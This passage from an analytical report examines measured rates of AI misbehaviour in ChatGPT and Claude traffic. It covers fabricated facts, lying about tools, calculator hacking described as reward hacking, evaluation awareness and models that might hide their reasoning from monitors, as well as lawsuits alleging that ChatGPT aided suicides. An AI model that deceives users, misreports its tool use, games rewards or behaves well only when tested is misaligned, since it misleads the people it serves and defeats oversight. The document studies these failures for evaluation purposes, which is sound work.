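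| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% |
| Coding deception | 47% | 17% |

These large improvements fit the idea of a bad habit that different rewards can weaken, but they do not prove it. The two models also differ in other ways, and a model with its own aims could learn to admit failure on such tasks while keeping those aims.

This behaviour returned in some tests. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 answered questions about missing images 88.8 per cent of the time when the prompt imposed a strict format, such as "Only output an integer", compared with 34.3 per cent for GPT-5.1. OpenAI's explanation is that GPT-5.2 put the formatting instruction ahead of admitting that it could see no image. However, strict formatting can't fully explain the increase, because GPT-5.2 still made up an answer 54 per cent of the time when the format was looser, compared with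 34.1 per cent for GPT-5.1.

Some of what graders call deception is also fairly trivial. In OpenAI's comparison on real traffic, GPT-5 Thinking did worse than o3 in one category, in which the model chose not to cite sources despite standing instructions to do so. In many of those cases, there was no relevant source to cite. The rates in the June 2026 paper give a small exaggeration the same weight as a dangerous lie.

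These figures are evidence against the modest claim, inferred from everyday use, that models do not mistreat the people they work for. A rate of one turn in a few hundred is low, but far too high to dismiss these cases as freak events. In many of them, the model's own reasoning contradicts what it told the user. I would not call most of them sinister.

The figures are less relevant to the ambitious claim that models have no agenda of their own, because none of the categories was designed to detect one. A reply that used accurate statements to nudge a user towards some cause could pass all eight checks for misaligned actions. Williams and colleagues did search GPT-5.4's conversations automatically for kinds of misalignment missing from their list. They found none, though they could expect the search to detect only behaviour that occurred in more than about three turns per 100,000. This is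 mild evidence against a common and recognisable agenda, but the search could have missed a rare or subtle one.

All of this relies on models continuing to write out their reasoning legibly. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), warns that the company may fail to detect some misbehaviour if future models reason less legibly, skip steps or learn to hide their intent. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that its reasoning reveals less about what it is doing. If the measured rate of fabricated facts falls in later models, they may have become more honest, or their reasoning may no longer reveal the fabrications.

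### Changes from week to week

Some of the differences in the two tables are only weak evidence that GPT-5.4 does worse than GPT-5.2. The harassment rate rose from 56.0 to 63.4, but the first figure is based on only about 112 flagged turns, and chance alone could produce a gap of that size. The apparent fivefold rise in extremism starts from about two flagged turns.

Rates also change while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues tracked each category weekly through the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and compared the changes within each deployment with the changes from one model to the next. The median change was larger within a deployment than between models, and changes between models were larger only above the 75th percentile. People ask for different things in different weeks, and OpenAI sometimes altered the models' standing instructions after release, so the researchers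 could not separate the causes.

The new model probably accounts for most of the rise in lying about tools, from 65.0 to 206.8. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.2's conversations with GPT-5.4 writing the last turn, the rate was 198.2, even though the users' messages were the same. For emotional reliance, the replay gave a rate of 10.6, close to GPT-5.2's and far below GPT-5.4's later rate of 32.1. Either users' conversations had changed by March 2026, or the replay failed to reproduce something about real use.

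There is no general trend across the four models. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, help with violent crime fell from 35.2 to 15.9 per 100,000 turns and help with non-violent crime fell from 31.0 to 11.4, while harassment rose from 32.0 to 63.4 and hate rose from 11.4 to 39.0.

### Earlier figures and changing measurements

OpenAI's earlier system cards give an overall deception rate for each model, and the GPT-5 card also breaks its rates down by type. The cards define deception as a reply that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions.

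| Model | Responses flagged as deceptive | Source |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 4.8% | GPT-5 system card, August 2025 |
| GPT-5 Thinking (near-final version) | 2.1% | GPT-5 system card, August 2025 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 7.7% | GPT-5.2 system card, December 2025 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 1.6% | GPT-5.2 system card, December 2025 |

The December figures come from OpenAI's trials of models on live traffic before GPT-5.2's release. GPT-5.1's high rate shows that improvement has not been steady. Calculator hacking may explain part of that high rate, since OpenAI reports that it was the most frequent misaligned behaviour it measured in any GPT-5 model up to GPT-5.4.

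For the August figures, OpenAI estimated that its monitor had a precision of 81 per cent and a recall of 84 per cent. Correcting for these would lower GPT-5 Thinking's rate only slightly, from 2.1 to about 2.0 per cent. But OpenAI measured them on an internal collection of deceptive and honest conversations, and precision depends on the share that are deceptive. If half of that collection was deceptive, the monitor must have wrongly flagged about 20 per cent of the honest conversations. It flagged only 2.1 per cent of all conversations in the realistic sample, so the honest ones in such a collection would have to be much harder to classify than ordinary conversations. The monitor's precision on real traffic could be quite different from 81 per cent.

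The system-card rates also differ from those in the June 2026 paper. OpenAI put GPT-5.2's deception rate at 1.6 per cent. In the paper, the rates for all eight misaligned actions add up to 0.95 per cent for the same model, so at most that share of turns contained any of them. The two studies used different samples and classified deception differently, so comparing 4.8 per cent for o3 with 1.04 per cent for GPT-5.4 does not show that the rate fell by nearly four-fifths.

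Before each release, OpenAI now forecasts how often the new model will break its content rules, not counting other safeguards that may block a reply before the user sees it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) forecast that 99.9534 per cent of outputs would comply with the harassment policy, which means about 47 violations per 100,000 outputs. The forecast for GPT-5.5 was 56 per 100,000. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gave a figure of 8.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, an apparent drop of 85 per cent in under three months.

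Most of that drop probably came from large changes OpenAI made to its forecasting method in between. When OpenAI applied the new method to both models, it found statistically significant differences only in sexual content and mental health. It found none in harassment, so GPT-5.5 must also have scored far below 56 under the new method.

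## Replaying real conversations to predict and check failure rates

Companies can measure how a model behaves in ordinary use only after they release it. OpenAI estimates this behavior before release with a method it calls deployment simulation, in which the unreleased model answers messages that people sent to an older one. The method might also help outsiders check a company's figures, because anyone with a suitable set of conversations can replay them.

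### How a replay works

Suppose a user plans a holiday with GPT-5.2 and, in their fourth message, asks for the total cost. To replay this conversation, researchers keep everything up to and including that message, delete the rest, and have GPT-5.4 write the next reply. Williams and colleagues set out the full procedure in five steps:

1. Draw a uniform random sample of user messages from recent traffic, with identifying details removed, and keep each conversation up to that message.
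2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to the real product.
3. Run an automated search through the new replies for kinds of misalignment that nobody is tracking yet.
4. Add anything important to the list of tracked behaviours, then freeze the grader's prompt for each one. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model, and compare the results with the forecast.

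Freezing the graders stops researchers from adjusting them once they know the result. It also means that the predicted and measured rates can agree when both are wrong. A grader that misses half of all lies before release will probably miss about half of them afterward too, so both rates will be too low.

Each replay produces only one new reply, so it cannot show how a user would have reacted or where the conversation would have gone. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments, but this did not noticeably improve their estimates.

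### How accurate the forecasts were

The main test was on GPT-5.4. The researchers registered forecasts for 20 categories in early March 2026, just before the model's release. They then made the replays more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the real results until the next day, so the final forecasts were blind, though not made entirely before release. For GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the researchers worked out afterwards what the method would have forecast.

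These are some of the GPT-5.4 results, per 100,000 assistant turns:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2's actual rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

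Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across all 20 categories and three releases. According to OpenAI, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

The correlation is less impressive than it sounds. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 between the forecasts and the outcome, but GPT-5.2's old rates also correlate with the outcome at about 0.87. Much of the correlation arises because some failures, such as fabricated facts, are always far more common than others, such as extremism.

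Forecasting whether a rate will rise or fall is harder. Williams and colleagues compared replays with OpenAI's challenging prompts, which are conversations on which earlier models had done badly. Among categories of disallowed content, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases and the challenging prompts in 7. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the prompts could not indicate a direction. With small changes included, the replays were right in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

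The replays did no better overall than simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2. To compare the two approaches, the researchers scored each forecast by how unlikely it made the actual result. If a forecast gives a failure rate of p, and the grader then flags K of N turns, the score is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)]

and a lower score is better. The replays scored better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. The p-value was 0.66, far above the 0.05 that researchers usually treat as the limit for a significant result. This scoring gives a lot of weight to common failures, so the replays' success with lying about tools roughly cancelled out their bad miss on fabricated facts.

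Replays predicted the new rate better than the old rate did in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. However, using the old rate as the forecast is bound to do badly in categories chosen because their rates changed, and nobody knows beforehand which those will be. The results support using replays to flag large changes, as OpenAI did in the GPT-5.4 system card, more than they support treating each forecast as a precise estimate.

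The researchers also corrected two mistakes after seeing the results. One was the copying error in GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts. With the incorrect figure of 74, the forecast of 127.2 looked closer to the actual rate than the old rate did. Correcting it raised the p-value for the comparison with old rates from 0.20 to 0.66. The other mistake had made the forecasts from challenging prompts look worse than they were. Fixing that raised the p-value for the comparison with challenging prompts from 0.006 to 0.047. Williams and colleagues say readers should not treat this last result as confirmation, even though it falls below 0.05, because they made the correction after seeing the outcome.

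### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking, in which the model passes off a sum as a web search, first appeared with GPT-5.1, and OpenAI had not been tracking it. OpenAI classes it as reward hacking, or finding a way to score well in training without doing what the score was meant to measure. The GPT-5.4 system card lists it as "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which suggests the fake search let the model avoid citing sources. The sum may well be correct, but the model misleads the user about where the answer came from.

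Calculator hacking was the only significant new kind of misalignment that Williams and colleagues knew of in ChatGPT traffic across the four releases, so it is the only real test of step 3. They concluded that the automated search would have found it in replays before GPT-5.1's release. A replay can reveal a fault like this even if the older model never had it, because the new model writes the reply. But calculator hacking was fairly common in GPT-5.1, and the researchers already knew about it. They describe the result as limited evidence that the search is sensitive enough.

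The forecast rate for GPT-5.4 from the replays was 1.7 per 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The forecast implied that the problem had almost disappeared since GPT-5.2, when it had more than tripled.

To find out why, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect replay would give the same failure rates as real use, so any large gap must come from the replay conditions, not from a change in what users ask. Those conditions accounted for most of the largest errors, including this one. Without them, the worst remaining forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and they have since fixed it.

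Some evidence suggests that the fix helped. In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI reports replaying GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5 itself. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned actions, though several of the errors for misaligned actions were too large to be due to chance. Replays with GPT-5.6 Sol showed no calculator hacking. Given the GPT-5.4 forecast, I would want to see the rate in real use before concluding that the behaviour has gone. OpenAI also said that it could not fairly check its GPT-5.5 forecasts because it had changed the method too much since making them.

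Tools generally make replays harder. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and it would be dangerous to let an unreleased model repeat them on live systems. Williams and colleagues instead had another language model simulate the tools' results. They gave the simulator the original record of the session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results, and read-only access to network services.

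They tested the simulator with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff. A separate model saw a real and a simulated ending to the same session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 49.5 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Without the extra information, it had picked the simulated one only 11.6 per cent of the time. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), in a later replay of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about 53 per cent fewer flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that its staff use these agents differently from how outside customers do.

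### Why realistic traffic matters

Models can often recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may then behave better than they would in real use. This is a serious problem for the optimistic argument from section one, because good behaviour in a test might show only that the model recognised the test.

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They had a separate copy of the model classify each full record as real use or a test. They also searched GPT-5.2's chain of thought for statements that someone was testing its alignment, and for metagaming, which is any reasoning about how someone will oversee or judge the model's work.

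| Measure | Real use | Replays | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector classifies the record as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests, 0% in capability tests |
| Reasoning includes metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

The detector's reasoning suggests it relied mostly on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or requests for a file called solution.py. When it mistook real conversations for tests, the users were mostly trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

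Real use and replays should be similar, since a replayed conversation is a real one with a new final reply. The large gap between both of them and conventional tests matters more. If GPT-5.2 behaved well only when it noticed a test, it should behave badly in ordinary conversations, which contain few signs of one. A low failure rate in real or replayed traffic is therefore better evidence of good behaviour than the same rate in an obvious test.

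This doesn't rule out every kind of concealment. A model might assume someone could always be watching, or it might misbehave only when a rare opportunity came up. A replay of a million conversations would probably miss a failure that happens once in ten million. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. In several of the alignment tests, the detector classified every record as a test, but GPT-5.2's reasoning never mentioned being tested.

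### Replaying a public dataset

Outside researchers could use this method to check companies' claims, but they can't get the private conversations. The best-known public substitute is WildChat. To build it, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on a public website, without requiring an account, to people who agreed to share their chats. Between April 2023 and May 2024, they collected just over a million conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses.

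WildChat's users were probably not typical of ChatGPT's users today. About 22 per cent of conversations came from the United States, 16 per cent from Russia and 10 per cent from China. In a sample of 1,000, Zhao and colleagues classified 62 per cent of the English requests as writing help or creative writing and only 7 per cent as coding. At least one of two automated filters flagged 10.5 per cent of user turns and 6.6 per cent of chatbot turns as toxic, and most of the flagged user turns were sexual. Many users also pasted in jailbreaks they had found online. The most successful of seven common jailbreaks got a flagged reply 71 per cent of the time.

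OpenAI could test whether such old and unusual data is still useful by comparing it with its recent private traffic. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The failure rates in these replays differed from the real ones by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for replays of recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat replays also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in a given category 63.9 per cent of the time, where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

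Some individual estimates had much larger errors than these averages. In a similar study of five OpenAI models, Sheahan and Carroll found that 95 per cent of the estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish a failure that affects one turn in 300 from one that affects one in 100,000, but not to tell whether a company had halved its failure rate.

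Both studies also repeated the grading without the chain of thought, as outsiders would have to. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the average error for misaligned actions rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this increase may have been due to chance. In Sheahan and Carroll's study, the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

Predictions from WildChat are least accurate for the six failures that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents, which are fabricated facts, misrepresented work, lying about tools, concealed uncertainty, calculator hacking and claimed background work. They report errors about 37 times larger for these categories than for the rest. That figure is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6 that they give for all misalignment categories, so a few extreme misses may have inflated it. The six include the four most common ways ChatGPT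 misleads its users, so WildChat is least reliable for the failures that matter most to the claim that models don't mistreat the people they work for.

The likely reason is that WildChat contains few long tasks with tools. About 67 per cent of the conversations that Sheahan and Carroll replayed had no more than two user turns, and in 3 per cent the user only said hello. A newer, larger release of WildChat runs until July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's chatbot use changes over time, found huge spikes in the later traffic that did not look like real conversation. The study used only data from before September 2024 to avoid most of this activity.

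### Comparing different companies' models

WildChat is public, so researchers can also use it to compare models from companies that would never share their private conversations with one another. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies respond to the same 10,000 WildChat prompts. Because companies have different rules about acceptable content, Sheahan and Carroll asked GPT-5.4 Thinking to judge whether each reply contained anything it considered misaligned, rather than using OpenAI's list of categories. Each model's single score can therefore mix very different faults, such as a lie about finished work and a harmful answer that the user asked for.

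Sheahan and Carroll compared their ranking with results from Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, which Jan Leike relied on in his case for optimism. Although Petri's conversations are invented and designed to provoke serious misbehaviour, the two methods ranked the 11 models they had in common almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.973, and agreed on which model was better in 53 of 55 pairs. They took the Petri results from a chart in Leike's essay and had to infer some models' names from their release dates.

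Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for this agreement and don't know which is right. Ordinary conversations may reveal something general about a model's safety that also predicts how it will behave when the stakes are high. If so, the record of everyday use is more informative about dangerous behaviour than it seems. Or Petri's overall scores may depend largely on ordinary faults, such as invented facts, poor handling of uncertainty and too much compliance. In that case, the agreement would show only that both methods measure general quality, and would be little evidence of whether a model would deceive its overseers when it mattered.

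I find the cautious explanation more plausible, because newer models tended to do better on both measures. Two tests of different things can produce similar rankings if companies improve both over time. Comparing models released at about the same time would be more informative. It would also help to separate Petri's scores for serious deception from its scores for everyday faults, and check whether WildChat still predicts the deception scores.

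The judge, GPT-5.4, may also have favoured OpenAI's models. It rated the replies without being told which model wrote them, but OpenAI trains its models to follow similar policies, so it may have rated replies like its own more highly. When Sheahan and Carroll repeated the comparison with o3 as the judge, only 5 of 105 pairs changed order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could have the same bias. The close match with Petri's ranking is more reassuring, because Petri comes from a competitor and a strong bias towards OpenAI would probably have made the two rankings differ more.

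## Company figures on users in distress

OpenAI's failure rates measure ChatGPT's behavior. Companies also publish estimates of how many users seem to be in distress, which readers can easily mistake for counts of people harmed by a chatbot. The best-known estimates come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, released in late October 2025, about two months after the parents of a 16-year-old boy sued the company over his suicide.

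### What OpenAI and Anthropic counted

OpenAI estimated how often three kinds of distress appear in a given week:

| Condition | What counts | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | Possible signs of a mental health emergency of this kind | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide and self-harm | For users, explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent; for messages, also implicit signs and suicidal thoughts | 0.15% | 0.05% |
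| Emotional reliance | Possible signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT, for example at the expense of relationships, health or obligations | 0.15% | 0.03% |

OpenAI called such conversations extremely rare. But Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* put ChatGPT's weekly users at about 800 million at the time, so the first row represents about 560,000 people and each of the others about 1.2 million. One person can appear in more than one row.

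OpenAI does not seem to have replaced these estimates. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gave no new ones, and in September NPR (2026) still used the 2025 data to estimate that more than a million people a week discuss suicide and self-harm with ChatGPT. The service has since grown to 1.2 billion weekly users. If the shares have not changed, the first row now represents about 840,000 people and each of the other rows about 1.8 million.

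These percentages are uncertain. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of real cases, but it did not publish its system's precision or recall. If the system wrongly flagged one in 2,000 users who show no sign of psychosis or mania, those errors would account for 0.05 of the 0.07 per cent, and fewer than a third of the flagged users would be real cases.

Anthropic's figures describe a much broader group. For *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), Anthropic ran Clio on about 4.5 million conversations from free and Pro accounts and classed 2.9 per cent as affective, meaning that the user came to Claude out of an emotional or psychological need. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5 per cent of all conversations. Most affective conversations were about advice or coaching, and someone worried about a job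 search could count, so the 2.9 per cent doesn't mean that Claude's users are in crisis more often than ChatGPT's. The University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice* describes a later Anthropic analysis, which found that about 6 per cent of a million conversations sought personal advice. That category includes questions about careers and money, so the two percentages don't show that emotional use has doubled.

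Anthropic counted conversations, not users, so it could not see whether anyone was becoming dependent on Claude. It also left out extreme patterns of use and any reinforcement of delusions, which it said needed separate study. It has since rated how vulnerable users seemed in its study of 1.5 million conversations. Before counting, the researchers removed requests for stories and fictional dialogue. This suits a study of people who talk to Claude about themselves, but it would exclude a conversation in which a suicidal user asked for a story about someone like them.

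There are few figures from other developers to compare with these. Transluce, a non-profit that studies how AI systems behave, has released a dataset on how people discuss mental health with chatbots, but it covers only ChatGPT and Claude.

### The user's condition and the model's conduct

OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT users showed signs of being suicidal is, on its own, almost no evidence of whether the model acts against its users. The estimate would have been the same if ChatGPT had replied perfectly to all of them. The share might even rise as a model improves, because people may confide more in a chatbot that responds well.

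A user's distress and the model's behavior are harder to separate over a longer period. A model's replies can encourage the attachment that OpenAI counts as emotional reliance, and several plaintiffs say that ChatGPT fed their delusions. A one-week count cannot distinguish someone who arrived in crisis from someone whose condition worsened over months of conversation.

To judge the model's conduct, we need to know how it replied. OpenAI published several measures of this for an update to GPT-5, ChatGPT's default model, that it released on 3 October 2025:

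| Subject | August version's compliance on test | October version's compliance on test | Fall in non-compliant replies in real use | Fall in undesired replies since GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27% | 92% | 65% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | About 80% | 42% |

A reply is compliant if it follows OpenAI's own guidelines, for example by directing a suicidal user to a crisis line or declining to affirm a delusion. Each test had more than 1,000 conversations, and language models graded the replies. Psychiatrists and psychologists separately reviewed more than 1,800 replies to compare the new model with GPT-4o, an older model that many of the lawsuits concern.

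The tests probably exaggerate the improvement. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the mental health and emotional reliance tests are built around existing models' failures, and almost any different model would do better on those. On the psychosis test, non-compliant replies fell by 89 per cent, from 73 to 8 per cent, whereas OpenAI estimated a 65 per cent drop in real use.

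OpenAI reported the improvement in real use only as a relative change. A fall of 65 per cent could mean that bad replies went from 10 per cent to 3.5 per cent, or from 1 per cent to 0.35 per cent, so outsiders can't work out from these figures how often ChatGPT gave a suicidal person a bad answer.

Clinicians don't always agree on what a bad answer is. When two of them rated the same reply as desirable or undesirable, they agreed only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. Guessing would produce 50 per cent agreement if half the replies were bad. A score such as 97 per cent therefore depends a good deal on whose judgment the grader has learned to follow.

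### Multiplying the two

One might try to estimate the number of people ChatGPT fails by multiplying the share of users in crisis by the share of non-compliant replies. For suicidal planning, with today's user base, this gives

1.2 billion × 0.15% × 9% = 162,000 people a week

This is only a rough guide, because several of the assumptions behind it are doubtful.

The estimate of 162,000 assumes that the test's error rate applies to real conversations. OpenAI says it doesn't, so the estimate may be much too high. The calculation also combines a share of users from 2025 with a user count from late 2026, and counts every flagged user as a real case. "Non-compliant" may cover lapses ranging from leaving out a crisis line to helping someone plan their death.

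Another assumption pushes the estimate down. The 9 per cent is a rate per reply, so the multiplication works only if each person gets a single relevant reply. If each got 20, and failures occurred at random, the chance of at least one failure would be

1 − 0.91^20 = 85%

or about 1.5 million people a week. OpenAI has since reported better results. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, the company says its newer models follow its policies in about 99 per cent of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86 per cent for an earlier model. At 99 per cent, the chance of at least one failure in 20 replies is 18 per cent. In practice, failures probably cluster in a small number of long conversations, so fewer people would encounter them but some would encounter many.

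The multiplication also misses failures towards people who show no sign of distress. For example, a model can encourage dependence in someone who isn't yet dependent. For emotional reliance, 0.03 per cent of messages times a 3 per cent failure rate gives 0.9 failures per 100,000 messages, but OpenAI later measured 32.1 per 100,000 turns in GPT-5.4. Differences in the models and graders may explain some of the gap.

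### What the lawsuits allege

Court filings describe how one person's conversations developed over months, which the aggregate figures cannot do. But they present only one side's case, and lawyers choose which messages to quote.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT gave their 16-year-old son detailed suicide instructions. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that Raine began using the chatbot for schoolwork in September 2024 and soon started telling it about his suicidal thoughts. When he asked about methods in 2025, it allegedly encouraged him and helped him plan.

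OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. It argues that he misused the product and broke its terms of service, which forbid users to ask for advice on suicide. It also says the complaint quotes his chats selectively. According to OpenAI, he told ChatGPT that he had first had suicidal thoughts at 11 and that people he turned to for help had ignored him. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was blaming a boy for using ChatGPT as it was programmed to work. The chat logs cited in OpenAI's filing are under seal, so the public cannot check either account against them.

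Many similar cases have followed. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that a court had coordinated some of them into a single proceeding in California and that lawyers planned to file more. The company asked people to reserve judgment because first filings often omit important circumstances. One group of claims concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. His estate alleges that ChatGPT told him he was not crazy and that his mother was spying on him. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge rejected a related suit in state court as a reason to dismiss the estate's case. The judge did not decide whether ChatGPT had caused the deaths.

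Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October 2026. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, six months after the update that OpenAI said had made ChatGPT safer. According to the family's account in LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), Habib had been reading Marcus Aurelius and asked ChatGPT whether Stoicism was a cult. Over the next three months, the family says, ChatGPT steered him towards nihilism and presented suicide in a harmful way. Twenty-three days before he died, he asked it directly about ending his life, and his parents allege that OpenAI never alerted them. They also allege that on the night of his death ChatGPT helped him schedule an Instagram post to appear after he died.

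Raine raised the subject of suicide himself, and ChatGPT allegedly went along with him and helped. Habib's family makes the stronger claim in its complaint that ChatGPT led him "unprompted" into conversations that convinced him life was suffering and death was freedom (IT-Online, *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence*, 2026). If the transcripts bear this out, the model did more than follow its user. Even then, it need not have had a goal of its own, because a chatbot that keeps developing whatever theme holds a user's interest could do the same.

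Digital Trends, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reports at least seven suicides, a murder-suicide and a mass shooting linked to long ChatGPT conversations in 2025. A count of deaths can't establish whether ChatGPT caused them, because more than a million people a week discuss suicide with it, and some of them would die whatever it said. It may also have talked others out of suicide, and those conversations don't lead to lawsuits.

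### Disputes over the figures

Tech Policy Press' *We need to know more about how AI is affecting mental health* attributes much of what remains unknown to the "intentional opacity" of technology companies. In defense of its figures, OpenAI says outside clinicians reviewed its definitions and rated its models' replies. Their review gives some support to the definitions, but it isn't an audit, because the clinicians did not independently recount how many users were in crisis.

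Outsiders have made more progress in checking how models reply. In August 2026, Transluce published results from more than 50,000 conversations between 157 simulated users and 77 model versions from eight developers. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information about real use to make the simulations more realistic. Transluce scored the conversations with automated judges, using criteria it had developed with more than 30 clinical experts. By this measure, the newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2 to 36 per cent of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82 per cent for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

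Many of the simulated users were deliberately difficult cases, so these percentages are not rates in ordinary use. They do support OpenAI's claim that its models have improved, but they also show that models still often help with a practical task even when it suggests that the user is in danger. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios' *Study* (2026) that models are not great at detecting distress in requests for suicide-related fiction or farewell notes. The Instagram post in the Habib complaint would be a failure of this kind.

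OpenAI warned in 2025 that its later figures might not be comparable with its earlier ones, because it would keep refining its definitions and methods. Its newest test, announced in *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), does not update the old estimates. Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* notes that the test's 1,215 invented conversations do not reflect how often each topic comes up in ChatGPT. It also notes that OpenAI designed the test, chose one of its own models as the grader and published the results. OpenAI has made the test public, so other researchers can repeat it with a different grader.

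The company's figures also lack a baseline, so they don't show whether people who use ChatGPT are in crisis more or less often than similar people who don't. OpenAI correctly says that distress exists in every society and that some of its users will inevitably experience it, but this doesn't tell us how the rates compare. Surveys of the general population would not provide a fair comparison, because they ask every respondent about suicidal thoughts, whereas OpenAI can count only people who mention them to ChatGPT in a particular week.

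A dispute over OpenAI's protections for teenagers shows how hard it is to judge them from outside the company. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, by the Youth AI Safety Institute at the non-profit Common Sense Media, reports that testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and that no parent account received an alert. According to *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* in The Indian Express, OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to become active after accounts are linked, and that much of the testing may have ended before then. Common Sense Media said that it had linked some of the accounts long enough for alerts to become active, and that alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. OpenAI could help resolve the disagreement by publishing how often and how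 quickly its alerts reach parents when a real teenager is in danger.

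## Conversations that weaken the user's own judgment

OpenAI's graders look at one reply at a time, but some failures build up over a conversation. For example, a user may repeatedly ask whether a partner is lying, and the model may sound surer with each answer. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched for such conversations in about 1.5 million chats with Claude. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic.

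### Three kinds of distortion

Sharma and colleagues call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might distort this person's beliefs by leading them to think the land is worn-out scrub when endangered species live there. It might distort their value judgments by nudging them, without their noticing, into ranking economic needs above nature. Or it might distort their actions by drafting a public comment that they send because they are short of time, although it doesn't express their view.

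A transcript rarely shows a user's deeper values, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, meaning a conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, whether or not it does. They compare this to seeing a doctor, who controls prescriptions and shapes how patients understand their health. The potential is always there, but it does no harm if the doctor acts in the patient's interest.

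A conversation counted as actual harm only if it contained explicit evidence. For beliefs, users had to show that they now held a false belief because of what Claude told them, for instance by saying so or acting on it. For value judgments and actions, they also had to express regret or something like it and connect it to Claude's influence.

### From 1.5 million conversations to a rate

The sample was a random draw of 1,499,397 conversations from Claude.ai's consumer traffic between 12 and 19 December 2025. The analysis had four stages:

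1. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, removed conversations with no bearing on the question, such as debugging, and those in which the user was trying to misuse Claude. It kept 110,233, or 7.35 per cent.
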